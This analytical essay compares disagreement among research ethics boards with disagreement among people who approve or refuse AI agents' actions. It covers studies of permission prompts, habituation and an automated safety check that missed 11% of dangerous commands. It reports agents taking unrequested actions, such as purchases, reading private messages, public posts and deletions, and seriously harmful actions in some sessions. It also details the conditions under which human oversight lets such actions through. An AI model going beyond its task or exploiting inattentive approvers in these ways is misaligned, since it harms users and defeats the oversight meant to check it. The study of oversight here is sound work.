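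*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) examined 16 American boards that reviewed the same protocol for a trial of ventilator settings in patients with acute lung injury. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part.

The study also checked each approved consent form against the basic elements that federal regulations require. Three of the 16 forms contained them all. Among the other 13, each approved by a different board, six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. These omissions are stronger evidence of error than most of the findings about boards, because the study compared the forms with a written legal standard. The forms' reading level also varied, from about American eighth grade to college.

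Boards also differ in whether they ask for changes and in the kind of review they choose. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) summarises several American studies. In an asthma trial at 44 centres (Stair and colleagues, 2001), 91% of boards asked for changes to the consent form and 43% asked for changes to the protocol. When McWilliams and colleagues took a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 boards, seven considered the risk minimal and gave it an expedited review, while 24 reviewed it in full. Two of those boards picked at random would have chosen the same kind of review 64% of the time. The researchers waited 32 days on average for an expedited approval and 82 days for approval after a full review.

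The boards in Kästner and colleagues' own study seem to have agreed more. The researchers submitted a protocol for screening children for a rare inherited disease to 19 boards in Germany and Austria, and a protocol for a trial of a stroke treatment to 16. No board objected to either. Seven boards wanted changes to the consent documents for the screening study and eight for the stroke trial, but only two in each case suggested amending the protocol.

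However, those boards did not judge independently. The researchers first obtained approval from the board at each study's coordinating hospital and only then approached the others, which could see that another board had already approved the study. Four adopted an earlier decision without their own review. The two coordinating boards had asked for 19 and 15 changes, and no later board asked for more than ten. Some of that drop must be because the first board had already found the faults. The rest may be deference, but the design can't separate the two. To measure how much reviewers agree, a study has to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second.

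The number of boards in such studies can also overstate the number of separate judgments. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) followed a traumatic brain injury study through ethics approval at 66 centres in 18 countries. Denmark, Finland, France, Norway and Sweden, which account for 16 of the 66 centres, each had a single central approval that covered every centre in the country.

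No board rejected the protocol, but countries classified the study differently. Fourteen called it observational, meaning it would record patients' care without changing it. France and Hungary considered it interventional, Serbia classed it as both, and the Netherlands called it observational with diagnostic interventions. The right classification was not entirely clear, since several boards asked whether the study's brain scans and blood samples went beyond standard care.

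Eight countries gave their first approval without asking for changes or clarification, six needed one extra round of review and four needed two. The time from submission to final approval ranged from one day, in Serbia and Romania, to 535 days at one British centre, with a median of 114 days. Much of that variation reflects procedure, so a slow approval is poor evidence that a board had moral doubts. In Britain, for instance, each centre needed a further local approval after the national one.

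### A second look at approved research

Members of the same board vote alike far more often than separate boards reach the same decision. The National Academies describe a 1984 study by Rowan Chlebowski of one board at an American teaching hospital. In a year, the board considered 168 new protocols, deferred about 8%, rejected none, and decided unanimously in 97% of cases. Another board might still have decided differently. Members of one board hear the same discussion before they vote and may defer to the colleague who knows the subject best, and a second board would have had a different discussion.

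Reviewers for the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments re-examined a sample of 125 research protocols that federal departments had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people reviewed the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). About two-thirds of the protocols received a 1 or a 2, 18% a 3, and 14% a 4 or 5. Every protocol rated 4 or 5 involved more than minimal risk. Typical faults included consent forms that suggested patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely.

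So the later reviewers had considerable concerns about roughly one in seven approved protocols. But they only gave ratings and did not have to say whether they would have refused the study. They also worked from the paperwork alone, and 84 of the 125 protocols involved radiation, so the sample does not represent medical research in general. Even so, the exercise tested whether the approvals were sound, which can't be done by comparing verdicts.

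### Whether inconsistency is a fault

*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* argues that it is too simple to treat inconsistent verdicts as proof that boards are incompetent or capricious, as researchers often do. Griffen Allen goes further in the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* and defends some variation as useful.

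Allen argues in part that boards protect different people. Losing the ability to exercise strenuously might matter more to soldiers on active duty than to elderly patients, so a board at a military hospital could reasonably weigh that risk differently. Rosnow and colleagues point out that laws in some American states limit the information researchers may collect or the risks participants may run, so boards there must be stricter.

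Local conditions can't explain most of these differences, though. Rosnow and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Ceci and colleagues in which one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or rejected it. The boards in the English exercises worked under one national authority with the same ten domains. In the 54 decision letters from Angell and colleagues' three boards, community considerations were the least common kind of issue. If boards differed mainly because they were looking after different communities, they would probably mention those communities more often.

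Allen also argues that reasonable people disagree about risk and consent, so identical verdicts from people with different values would be surprising. This fits the transfusion trial well, since the three boards that rejected it could state and defend their reason. But it is a poor explanation for the herbal medicine trial. If six boards rejected that trial on principle, their minutes should show the principle, and Trace and Kolstoe could not find a clear reason there for choosing rejection over a provisional opinion.

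Allen would partly agree with this criticism, since Allen's main complaint is that boards do not share their reasons. Allen recommends that boards routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment. This would help distinguish disagreements of principle from oversights, but a researcher with an opt-out trial would still not know which group of boards to obey, and families would still receive different treatment in the meantime.

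Allen accepts that some variation has no good defence. A board may misunderstand the regulations, or may consistently underestimate risk because approval brings in money or prestige. The consent forms that lacked legally required elements are another example, whatever caused the omissions. Boards can also be too cautious, so an unusually strict board is not necessarily right. Rosnow and colleagues argue that deciding not to carry out a study needs ethical evaluation just as much as deciding to go ahead, because patients can lose a treatment that the research would have found.

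One response to conflicting verdicts is to have a single board review each study. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would require this for most of the research it funds at several institutions, and the policy was due to take effect in September 2017. Researchers no longer have to satisfy sixteen boards with sixteen consent forms, and participants at every site get the same protection. But the verdict still depends on which board reviews the study, and nobody can see whether another board would have disagreed. To find out, a second board would have to review the same protocol before learning the first board's decision, in an exercise similar to the English ones.

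## How differently people rule on the same agent action

When an agent goes beyond its task without doing anything plainly dangerous, the people supervising it disagree about as often as ethics boards do over a contentious protocol. When a clearly dangerous command appears among routine ones, people agree far more often, but mostly because they allow it. The main evidence for both findings comes from two studies published in August 2026, one by an independent researcher and one by Anthropic.

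### Seven actions that nobody requested

Yan built the simulated day around a trip, with an inbox to sort in the morning, a ride to the airport to arrange in the afternoon and remaining tasks to finish in the evening. Participants received $10 each and were told to make decisions as the agent worked, as if they were supervising a new assistant.

Everyone saw the same descriptions of the 18 actions, but three groups made their decisions in different ways. The 34 people in one group allowed or refused every action themselves. For another 44, a language model had already checked the actions, allowing eight and leaving the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose to always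 allow it, be asked each time, or never allow it, and this group saw prompts only where they had chosen to be asked. The table shows how many people approved each overreach action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | After an automated check | After setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
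| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
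| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

### How often two people agree

Agreement is easiest to measure in the group where all 34 people ruled on all seven cases. Each case gives 561 pairs of people to compare. On the airport call, 30 people approved and four refused, so 435 + 6 = 441 pairs agreed, or 79%. On the private messages, 12 approved and 22 refused, so 66 + 231 = 297 pairs agreed, or 53%. That is close to the minimum of 48%, which a 17–17 split would produce. The insurance, the timesheet and the bank transactions also had 12 approvals each, so agreement on them was 53% too. Agreement was 55% on the lounge pass and 66% on the public post.

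Adding up the seven actions gives

pairwise agreement = 2,309 / 3,927 = 0.588

The group approved 40.3% of these requests, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree with probability

0.403² + 0.597² = 0.519

The version of kappa used earlier for the three ethics boards is then

kappa = (0.588 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.14

AC1 is 0.21, close to kappa, because the verdicts split fairly evenly. The people who saw prompts after an automated check agreed slightly less, with pairwise agreement of 0.55 and a kappa of 0.09. The sample is only seven actions, so the rough 95% interval for the 0.588 is wide, from 0.50 to 0.68. For comparison, English ethics boards agreed on 49% to 68% of pairs when reviewing contentious protocols.

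Without the airport call, even the small kappa drops to −0.02. Between seven and 12 of the 34 participants approved each of the other six actions, so knowing which of the six the agent had proposed would barely help predict a participant's answer. This doesn't show that participants answered at random, because kappa would be about the same if a third of them had approved all six actions and the rest had refused all six.

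Participants distinguished overreach from the work they had asked for. They approved 352 of 374 requests (94%) for the 11 actions that the task required. Regardless of how the 22 refusals were spread, pairwise agreement on those actions was at least 0.89, and kappa for the whole day was at least 0.41. An organisation could fairly quote either this kappa or the 0.14. The 0.14 measures only whether people would stop the same overreach, while the 0.41 also reflects their ability to recognise the task they set.

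Annotators who label agent behaviour for research also disagree. In *DelegationBench* (2026), pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.47 to 0.60 on whether an agent should go ahead. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), the three annotators did not unanimously call for an intervention on any of the 56 actions.

### Why people's own rules protected them less

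Yan found that people who wrote standing rules before the agent could make its case blocked the least overreach. They blocked 40% of it, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve each action and 54% for those who worked with the automated check. After adjustment, the standing-rules group's rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that reviewed each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below that of the group that used the automated check (3.2 to 25.8). Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

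The assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. Among the 94 people recruited in the first round, the gap with the first group was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to ask them first, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

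That approval rate is high partly because some of the more cautious people weren't counted in it. Someone who had ruled out all access to private information, for example, never saw the prompt about private messages. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall. When automatic decisions are included, 148 of the 245 actions (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps people who had set rules took a prompt as a sign that the agent was following their rules, and became less careful. The experiment can't confirm that, because Yan did not ask participants why they approved.

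Some categories were too coarse for a firm rule to be attractive. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the user wanted. Only ten of 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked. Choosing to be asked was reasonable at the time, because they did not know what would come up that day.

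People also sometimes approved kinds of action they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulation, each participant said how an assistant should handle several kinds of action, such as buying an optional extra unasked. Yan found 56 prompts in the rules group where the participant had earlier answered "never" for that kind of action. Participants approved 24 of them. This is only weak evidence about whether people give the same answer twice, because the earlier question was general and the prompt named a specific purchase or file. Someone can object to unrequested purchases in general and still accept $12 of travel insurance.

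Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. An organisation that asked its approvers whether they felt in control would therefore not have learned that one arrangement let through one and a half times as much overreach as another.

### Sharing personal data

People differ about as much when they rule on requests for data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant by ruling on requests to share information with other services. Each person ruled on 20 requests and had four possible answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share.

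For banking services, 25% of answers were "always", 51% "yes, but ask next time", 11% "no, but ask next time" and 13% "never". These shares imply that two people given the same request would agree on whether to share the data at least 63% of the time, but could pick the same one of the four answers as little as 35% of the time. People may therefore approve the same request but disagree about whether their answer should apply to future requests.

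People disagreed much more about some kinds of data than others. Participants gave the appropriate answer on meeting details in 98.4% of cases, but withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases where a task needed it. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, notes that few items got the same verdict from everyone.

Some of the disagreement was about facts. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers included data the task did not need. Participants who believed this data was necessary shared it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for those who recognised it was unnecessary. So two people with the same attitude to privacy could give different verdicts because they disagreed about what a travel booking requires.

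People's decisions also depended on their personal habits. A model that predicted participants' answers without seeing their earlier decisions was right 66.9% of the time. Showing it the person's answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Those answers would have added little if everyone had judged each request the same way.

### Differences between developers

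The autonomy developers give agents also varies more between developers than between activities. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. In a statistical model of the ratings, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation (95% interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%).

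Developers most often granted agents high autonomy in testing, but 12% still supervised them closely. They granted it least often in planning, where 13% let agents work independently.

Neither source explains the other 70.3%, which includes measurement error and cases where someone is relaxed about one activity and strict about another. So a developer's general leaning is a better guide than the activity, but it still predicts any single rating rather poorly. The result also concerns autonomy in general. Wu and colleagues did not give the developers a common set of prompts, so the survey does not directly measure how often two of them would answer the same prompt the same way.

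Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105 people, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reading passwords and other secrets was the action that the fewest developers often approved without close review, at 21%, compared with 36% for using the internet or connected services.

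Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, though other differences between the two groups could still explain it.

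All of these results are self-reported by developers. "Careful" and "often" may mean different things to different people, and someone who barely reads prompts is unlikely to report accurately how many they approved without reading. The respondents, who came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, are also not a representative sample of developers.

The limits people set for agents vary just as much. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 56.1% would never give an agent administrator access, so two of them picked at random would agree about half the time on whether to rule it out. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 23.4% would never let one delete files. A fifth approved requests by default, while 22.4% wanted to be asked every time. Nearly a third (30.8%) said they were more careful at work than on personal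 projects.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Yan's participants regularly received doubtful requests, whereas in ordinary use of a coding agent nearly every prompt is harmless. The seeded test that Anthropic commissioned came closer to ordinary use. Its 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test measured whether they would refuse a single dangerous command.

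Their 143 refusals and 910 approvals make 553,878 possible pairs. Both testers approved in 413,595 of them and both refused in 10,153, so

pairwise agreement = (413,595 + 10,153) / 553,878 = 0.765

This agreement rate is a minimum for two people shown the same command. If testers saw different commands, and some were easier to recognise than others, two people judging the same command would have agreed more often on average. In nearly 98% of the pairs that agreed, both testers gave the wrong verdict. When one tester refused, the chance that another also refused was 13.5%.

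Pairwise agreement was therefore higher among these testers than among Yan's participants (0.76 against 0.59), but the testers caught far fewer bad actions (14% against 60%). Anyone choosing between the groups by agreement alone would pick the group that missed more bad actions.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check and the tester both stopped 137 commands, the check alone stopped 800, the tester alone stopped six, and 110 got past both. From these counts, requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might catch more if the check had already removed the routine prompts, since they would have fewer to read, but the experiment did not test this.

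The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, which would raise the catch rate.

Each tester also met only one hazard, so the study can show how a group divides, but not whether the 143 people who refused would refuse the next dangerous command too. If they would, an organisation could try to find such people and give them the important decisions. That would not work if refusal depended mostly on who happened to be paying attention at the time.

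Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check refused safe commands in the same sessions, so the comparison between them is incomplete. A check that blocks nearly everything would also block most dangerous commands. The omission matters more because Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepted the main conclusion the next day, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real". He pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the announcement's other claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. The tester study also needs independent confirmation. Its weaknesses can't easily explain the gap between 14% and 89%, but another team using other commands could get a quite different figure for people.

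### Fewer refusals as the prompts add up

According to Anthropic, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. At those rates, two testers would agree at least 72% of the time on the early commands and at least 90% on the later ones, so they became more consistent as they caught less.

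Loss of attention is the obvious explanation, and it fits what a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said about themselves, but the testers who saw the hazard late may also have included more people who were never going to read the command. Each tester saw a single hazard, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a 50th prompt. Placing the hazard at random would not remove this problem unless every session had the same number of prompts.

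*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, using 11,429 reviews from a seven-month period. Between the first and second half of each reviewer's record, the share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

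Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers comment when they find something to object to, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers were just as attentive. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality over time. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell as approval of agents' code rose, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything, but improvement in the agents could also explain this pattern. Reviewing finished code also gives people more time and material than a permission prompt does, so approval of permission prompts may not rise at the same rate.

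### Approvals in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, users approve nearly every action an agent asks to take. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. At that rate, two users shown the same prompt would agree at least 94% of the time.

This is weak evidence of how well they would catch a bad action. Most prompts are for safe commands, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which Anthropic sees as a sign of inattention to the prompts. But a plan concerns what the user wants built, and rejecting one can mean asking for a revision. A plan is also far more likely than a single command to contain something the user would change.

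Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June, 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw, and the largest difference between two users may be in which actions they let agents take without asking.

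Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, so the gap can't be attributed to the approvers alone.

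Anthropic used these results to justify August's switch to the automated check, which at first covered only its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes the check as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Because these prompts come from sessions where the check has already blocked several actions, the old approval rate may be a poor guide to how people will answer them.

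### What the prompt shows

People catch more requests that break a user's instructions when the approval prompt gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers gave 960 verdicts, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that it has filled with raw invoice rows. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

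Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 39 seconds |
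| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows, which tests the arrangement alone, could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The other differences are also uncertain, with 20 people per prompt.

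With the short description, volunteers split almost evenly on unsafe requests, so two of them might have agreed only half the time. With the fullest prompt, more people refused these requests, which raised the minimum agreement to 63%. But agreement on safe requests may have fallen, because a few more people refused those too. Averaged over both kinds of request, minimum agreement rose only from 68% to 70%, while the share of correct verdicts rose from 68% to 81%.

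Even with the short description, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups differed in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause. But on average, half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, and judging requests was their only task. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request per session, while they were busy coding. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main danger when violations are rare, and suggest that future experiments vary how often they occur. No one has yet done this with the same people and the same prompts, but a catch rate from a test full of bad requests is likely to overstate how well approvers would do when such requests are rare.

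## Estimating how reliable an approver is likely to be

Two reviewers picked at random agree on a difficult case roughly half to two-thirds of the time, whether the case is a research protocol or an agent's action. The table puts the main results on one scale. Its last column gives the average share of reviewers who chose the most popular verdict on each case.

| Reviewers and cases | Pairwise agreement | Average share choosing the most popular verdict |
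|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: 3 boards, 18 applications | 0.76 | 87% |
| Trace and Kolstoe: 15 boards, herbal medicine trial (exercise 19) | 0.49 | 60% |
| Trace and Kolstoe: 20 boards, sleep box study (exercise 20) | 0.61 | 75% |
| Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*: 12 boards, final opinions on the transfusion trial | 0.59 | 75% |
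| Yan: 34 approvers, 7 overreach actions | 0.59 | 71% |
| Yan: the same 34 approvers, 11 actions the task required | at least 0.89 | at least 94% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each | at least 0.76 | at least 86% |

These figures each depend heavily on the cases and on the verdicts available, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. The two figures of 0.76 are barely comparable, because the three boards agreed mainly on asking for changes and the testers mainly on approving.

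The boards' 0.76 may also be too high for ordinary applications in later years. Angell and colleagues' boards gave one favourable opinion in 54. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that two groups of British boards gave favourable opinions on 26% to 33% of applications in 2012 and 2013. Boards that regularly choose between approving a study and asking for changes have more opportunities to disagree.

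The lowest figures come from cases chosen or designed to be hard. Yan's 34 approvers agreed on 59% of pairs for the overreach actions, but on at least 77% for the whole simulated day. Only the mix of actions changed, while the people and the style of prompt stayed the same.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose every case has one right verdict, even if nobody knows what it is. If 60% of reviewers approve a request and 40% refuse it, then either 60% or 40% of them are right. Accuracy on that case can't exceed the share of reviewers in the larger camp. Averaging over all the cases gives a ceiling:

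average accuracy ≤ average share of reviewers choosing the most popular verdict

In exercise 19, nine of the 15 boards gave a provisional opinion, so at most 60% of the boards were right. On Yan's seven overreach actions, the majority consisted of 30, 22, 22, 22, 27, 23 and 22 of the 34 approvers. Those majorities account for 168 of the 238 verdicts, so at most 71% of the verdicts were right, whatever the right answers were.

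Of those 238 verdicts, 142 (60%) were right, judged by whether the task authorised the action. The whole gap between 60% and 71% comes from the call to the airport, the only overreach action that the majority got wrong.

Calculating this ceiling requires the split on each case, which many studies don't publish. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a related limit that requires only the average agreement. The average accuracy of a group of people labelling data can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each person as agreeing with themselves. The proof assumes that one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right. This limit gives a looser ceiling of 77% for Yan's approvers and 72% for exercise 19.

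High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Given how Anthropic's testers split, they could have been right as much as 86% of the time, but they were right 13.6% of the time. When there are only two possible verdicts, an evenly split group must be right exactly half the time, while a unanimous group may be right every time or never. Agreement is therefore most informative about accuracy when it is low.

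The ceiling doesn't apply where the right answer depends on the user. If one user would welcome a $25 lounge pass and another would resent it, the first can approve it and the second refuse it, and both be right. The ceiling does apply to employees who approve actions for one company under one policy, if the policy determines the right answer.

### Differences between ethics boards and approvers

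Pairwise agreement was 59% both among the 12 boards that ruled on the transfusion trial and among Yan's approvers. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the two kinds of reviewer differ in ways that push agreement in opposite directions.

A committee is likely to decide more consistently than one person, because combining its members' views hides much of their disagreement. According to the Health Research Authority, between seven and 15 members attend a research ethics board's meeting. Suppose 60% of all potential members would approve a certain study. Two members picked at random would agree 52% of the time. But if 11 members vote independently and the majority decides, a board would approve the study 75% of the time, and two such boards would agree 63% of the time.

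Real boards probably gain less than this, because their members influence one another. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, some members said that lead reviewers were important in guiding the discussion and that the chair was influential. Still, people who decide alone should agree with one another less often than boards do on equally hard cases.

A board spends about 45 minutes on a study, while Yan's approvers spent about eight seconds on an action. But Kutz (2009), in testimony to the US Congress titled *Human Subjects Research*, cites a 1996 finding that some American boards spent only one or two minutes on each review.

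Haste could raise or lower agreement. Two hurried people may notice different things and disagree more, or both may press Yes out of habit and agree more. The high agreement among Anthropic's testers looks more like the result of habit.

Boards can postpone a disagreement by asking for changes, as they did with the transfusion trial. Gale and colleagues count 11 boards that first asked for a written response, one more than Trace and Kolstoe do. With 11, agreement at that stage would be 83%. An approver who can only allow or refuse has to decide immediately, so the boards' final opinions are the fairer comparison.

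**A chance to ask questions.** Boards should agree more often when they can ask questions, because the answers can clear up misunderstandings. Questions don't always resolve a board's objections, though. All three boards that rejected the transfusion trial had spoken to a researcher. Yan's approvers could open a note showing an action's technical name, but they couldn't ask the agent to explain the action. Approvers who can ask may still be misled, because the answer comes from the agent whose action they are judging.

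**Volume.** The British boards in the ethics officer study considered about five applications per meeting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and describes users facing hundreds of prompts in a session. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Another 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information about what the action would do.

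Too many prompts push people towards the same answer, which raises agreement and lowers the catch rate. They may also divide users into those who still read prompts and those who have turned them off. Reports of problems can't show how common either group is, because users whose agents caused no trouble had little to report.

When bad requests are rare, approvers probably agree more often but catch a smaller share of the bad ones. Boards ask for changes to most studies, so their members have good reason to look for faults. Someone who has just approved 200 harmless commands has much less reason to expect a fault in the next one.

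Approvers should therefore agree less than boards do on contested actions, because they decide alone, without a provisional verdict or a chance to ask questions. Volume and rarity tend to increase agreement, mainly by making approval automatic. No study has measured these effects separately, so a board's 0.59 can't be reliably adjusted for approvers.

### Whether ethics boards belong in the estimate

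One could reasonably leave the boards out, because direct experiments on agent actions now exist and boards do a different job. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that a board has to judge only whether a study is acceptable enough to offer to potential participants, who then decide whether to join. Other people monitor safety once the research begins, whereas there may be no later check after an approver allows an agent to delete a database.

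Like Allen, Rosenfeld accepts some disagreement between boards if they explain it well, and considers consistent but wrong decisions as troubling as arbitrary differences. On this view, the 0.59 for the transfusion trial partly reflects reasonable moral disagreement, which has little to do with whether a programmer notices a dangerous command.

That objection is weaker for plainly bad proposals. Rosenfeld expects most boards to be at least competent enough to detect an obviously unethical study, but Kutz describes a test in which a board missed a dangerous one. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical device and a company to sell it, forged a researcher's medical licence, and sent a deliberately vague research plan to three commercial boards. One board approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably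 very safe". Another rejected it unanimously, and one of its members called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". An employee of the third called the plan "junk".

Three boards are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and the investigators chose boards with light paperwork requirements. The board that approved the plan also accepted a false statement that the regulator had already cleared the device. Its members didn't check the statement, although they had time to and the regulator's public database would have shown no clearance.

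The best reason to keep the boards is that they show how much people can still disagree after discussing a case under shared rules. The English boards had common rules and discussed each study, yet they still split on the herbal medicine and transfusion trials. A company that writes a policy for its approvers and gives them more time should therefore expect disagreement over contested actions. The agent experiments can't show how much disagreement remains after discussion, because their participants decided alone, although half of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had the user's written instructions to apply.

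The direct experiments should carry more weight in estimating the amount of disagreement. Without the boards, the estimate for contested actions would still be about 0.59.

### Estimates for three kinds of action

The ranges below are judgments based on several small or unusual studies. They are wider than any single study's statistical interval because differences between settings matter more than sampling error.

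| Kind of action | How often two approvers agree | How often an approver is right |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: the task requires it | about 90% (75% to 97%) | about 94% (86% to 97%) |
| Contested: it goes beyond the task but is not plainly dangerous | about 60% (50% to 70%) | at most about 70%, if there is one right answer |
| Clearly dangerous | 50% to 90%, depending on the catch rate | 5% to 20% in long coding sessions; perhaps 45% to 75% when people expect bad requests |

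For routine actions, the central figures come from Yan's approvers, who allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. The upper end comes from Claude Code users, who approve 97% of prompts. The lower end comes from Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who approved only 86% of safe requests when they had the fullest prompt. At that rate, two volunteers might have agreed on a safe request only 76% of the time. They had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests they saw were bad.

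The estimate for contested actions is close to the lowest possible value, because when a large group chooses between two options, at least about half of all pairs of people must agree. Knowing the broad kind of action doesn't help much in predicting a verdict. Before the simulated day, the 35 people in Yan's standing-rules group each judged two examples of each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. In 66 of the 140 comparisons, the same person gave different answers to the two examples.

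For clearly dangerous actions, the catch rate is more useful than agreement. If every approver has the same chance c of refusing, two of them agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

If two approvers decide independently and each has the same chance of catching any dangerous command, they will make the same decision on such a command 76% of the time when that chance is 14%, 50% of the time when it is 50%, and 76% of the time when it is 86%. An organisation that knew only that its approvers agreed on 76% of dangerous commands couldn't tell whether they stopped most of them or few.

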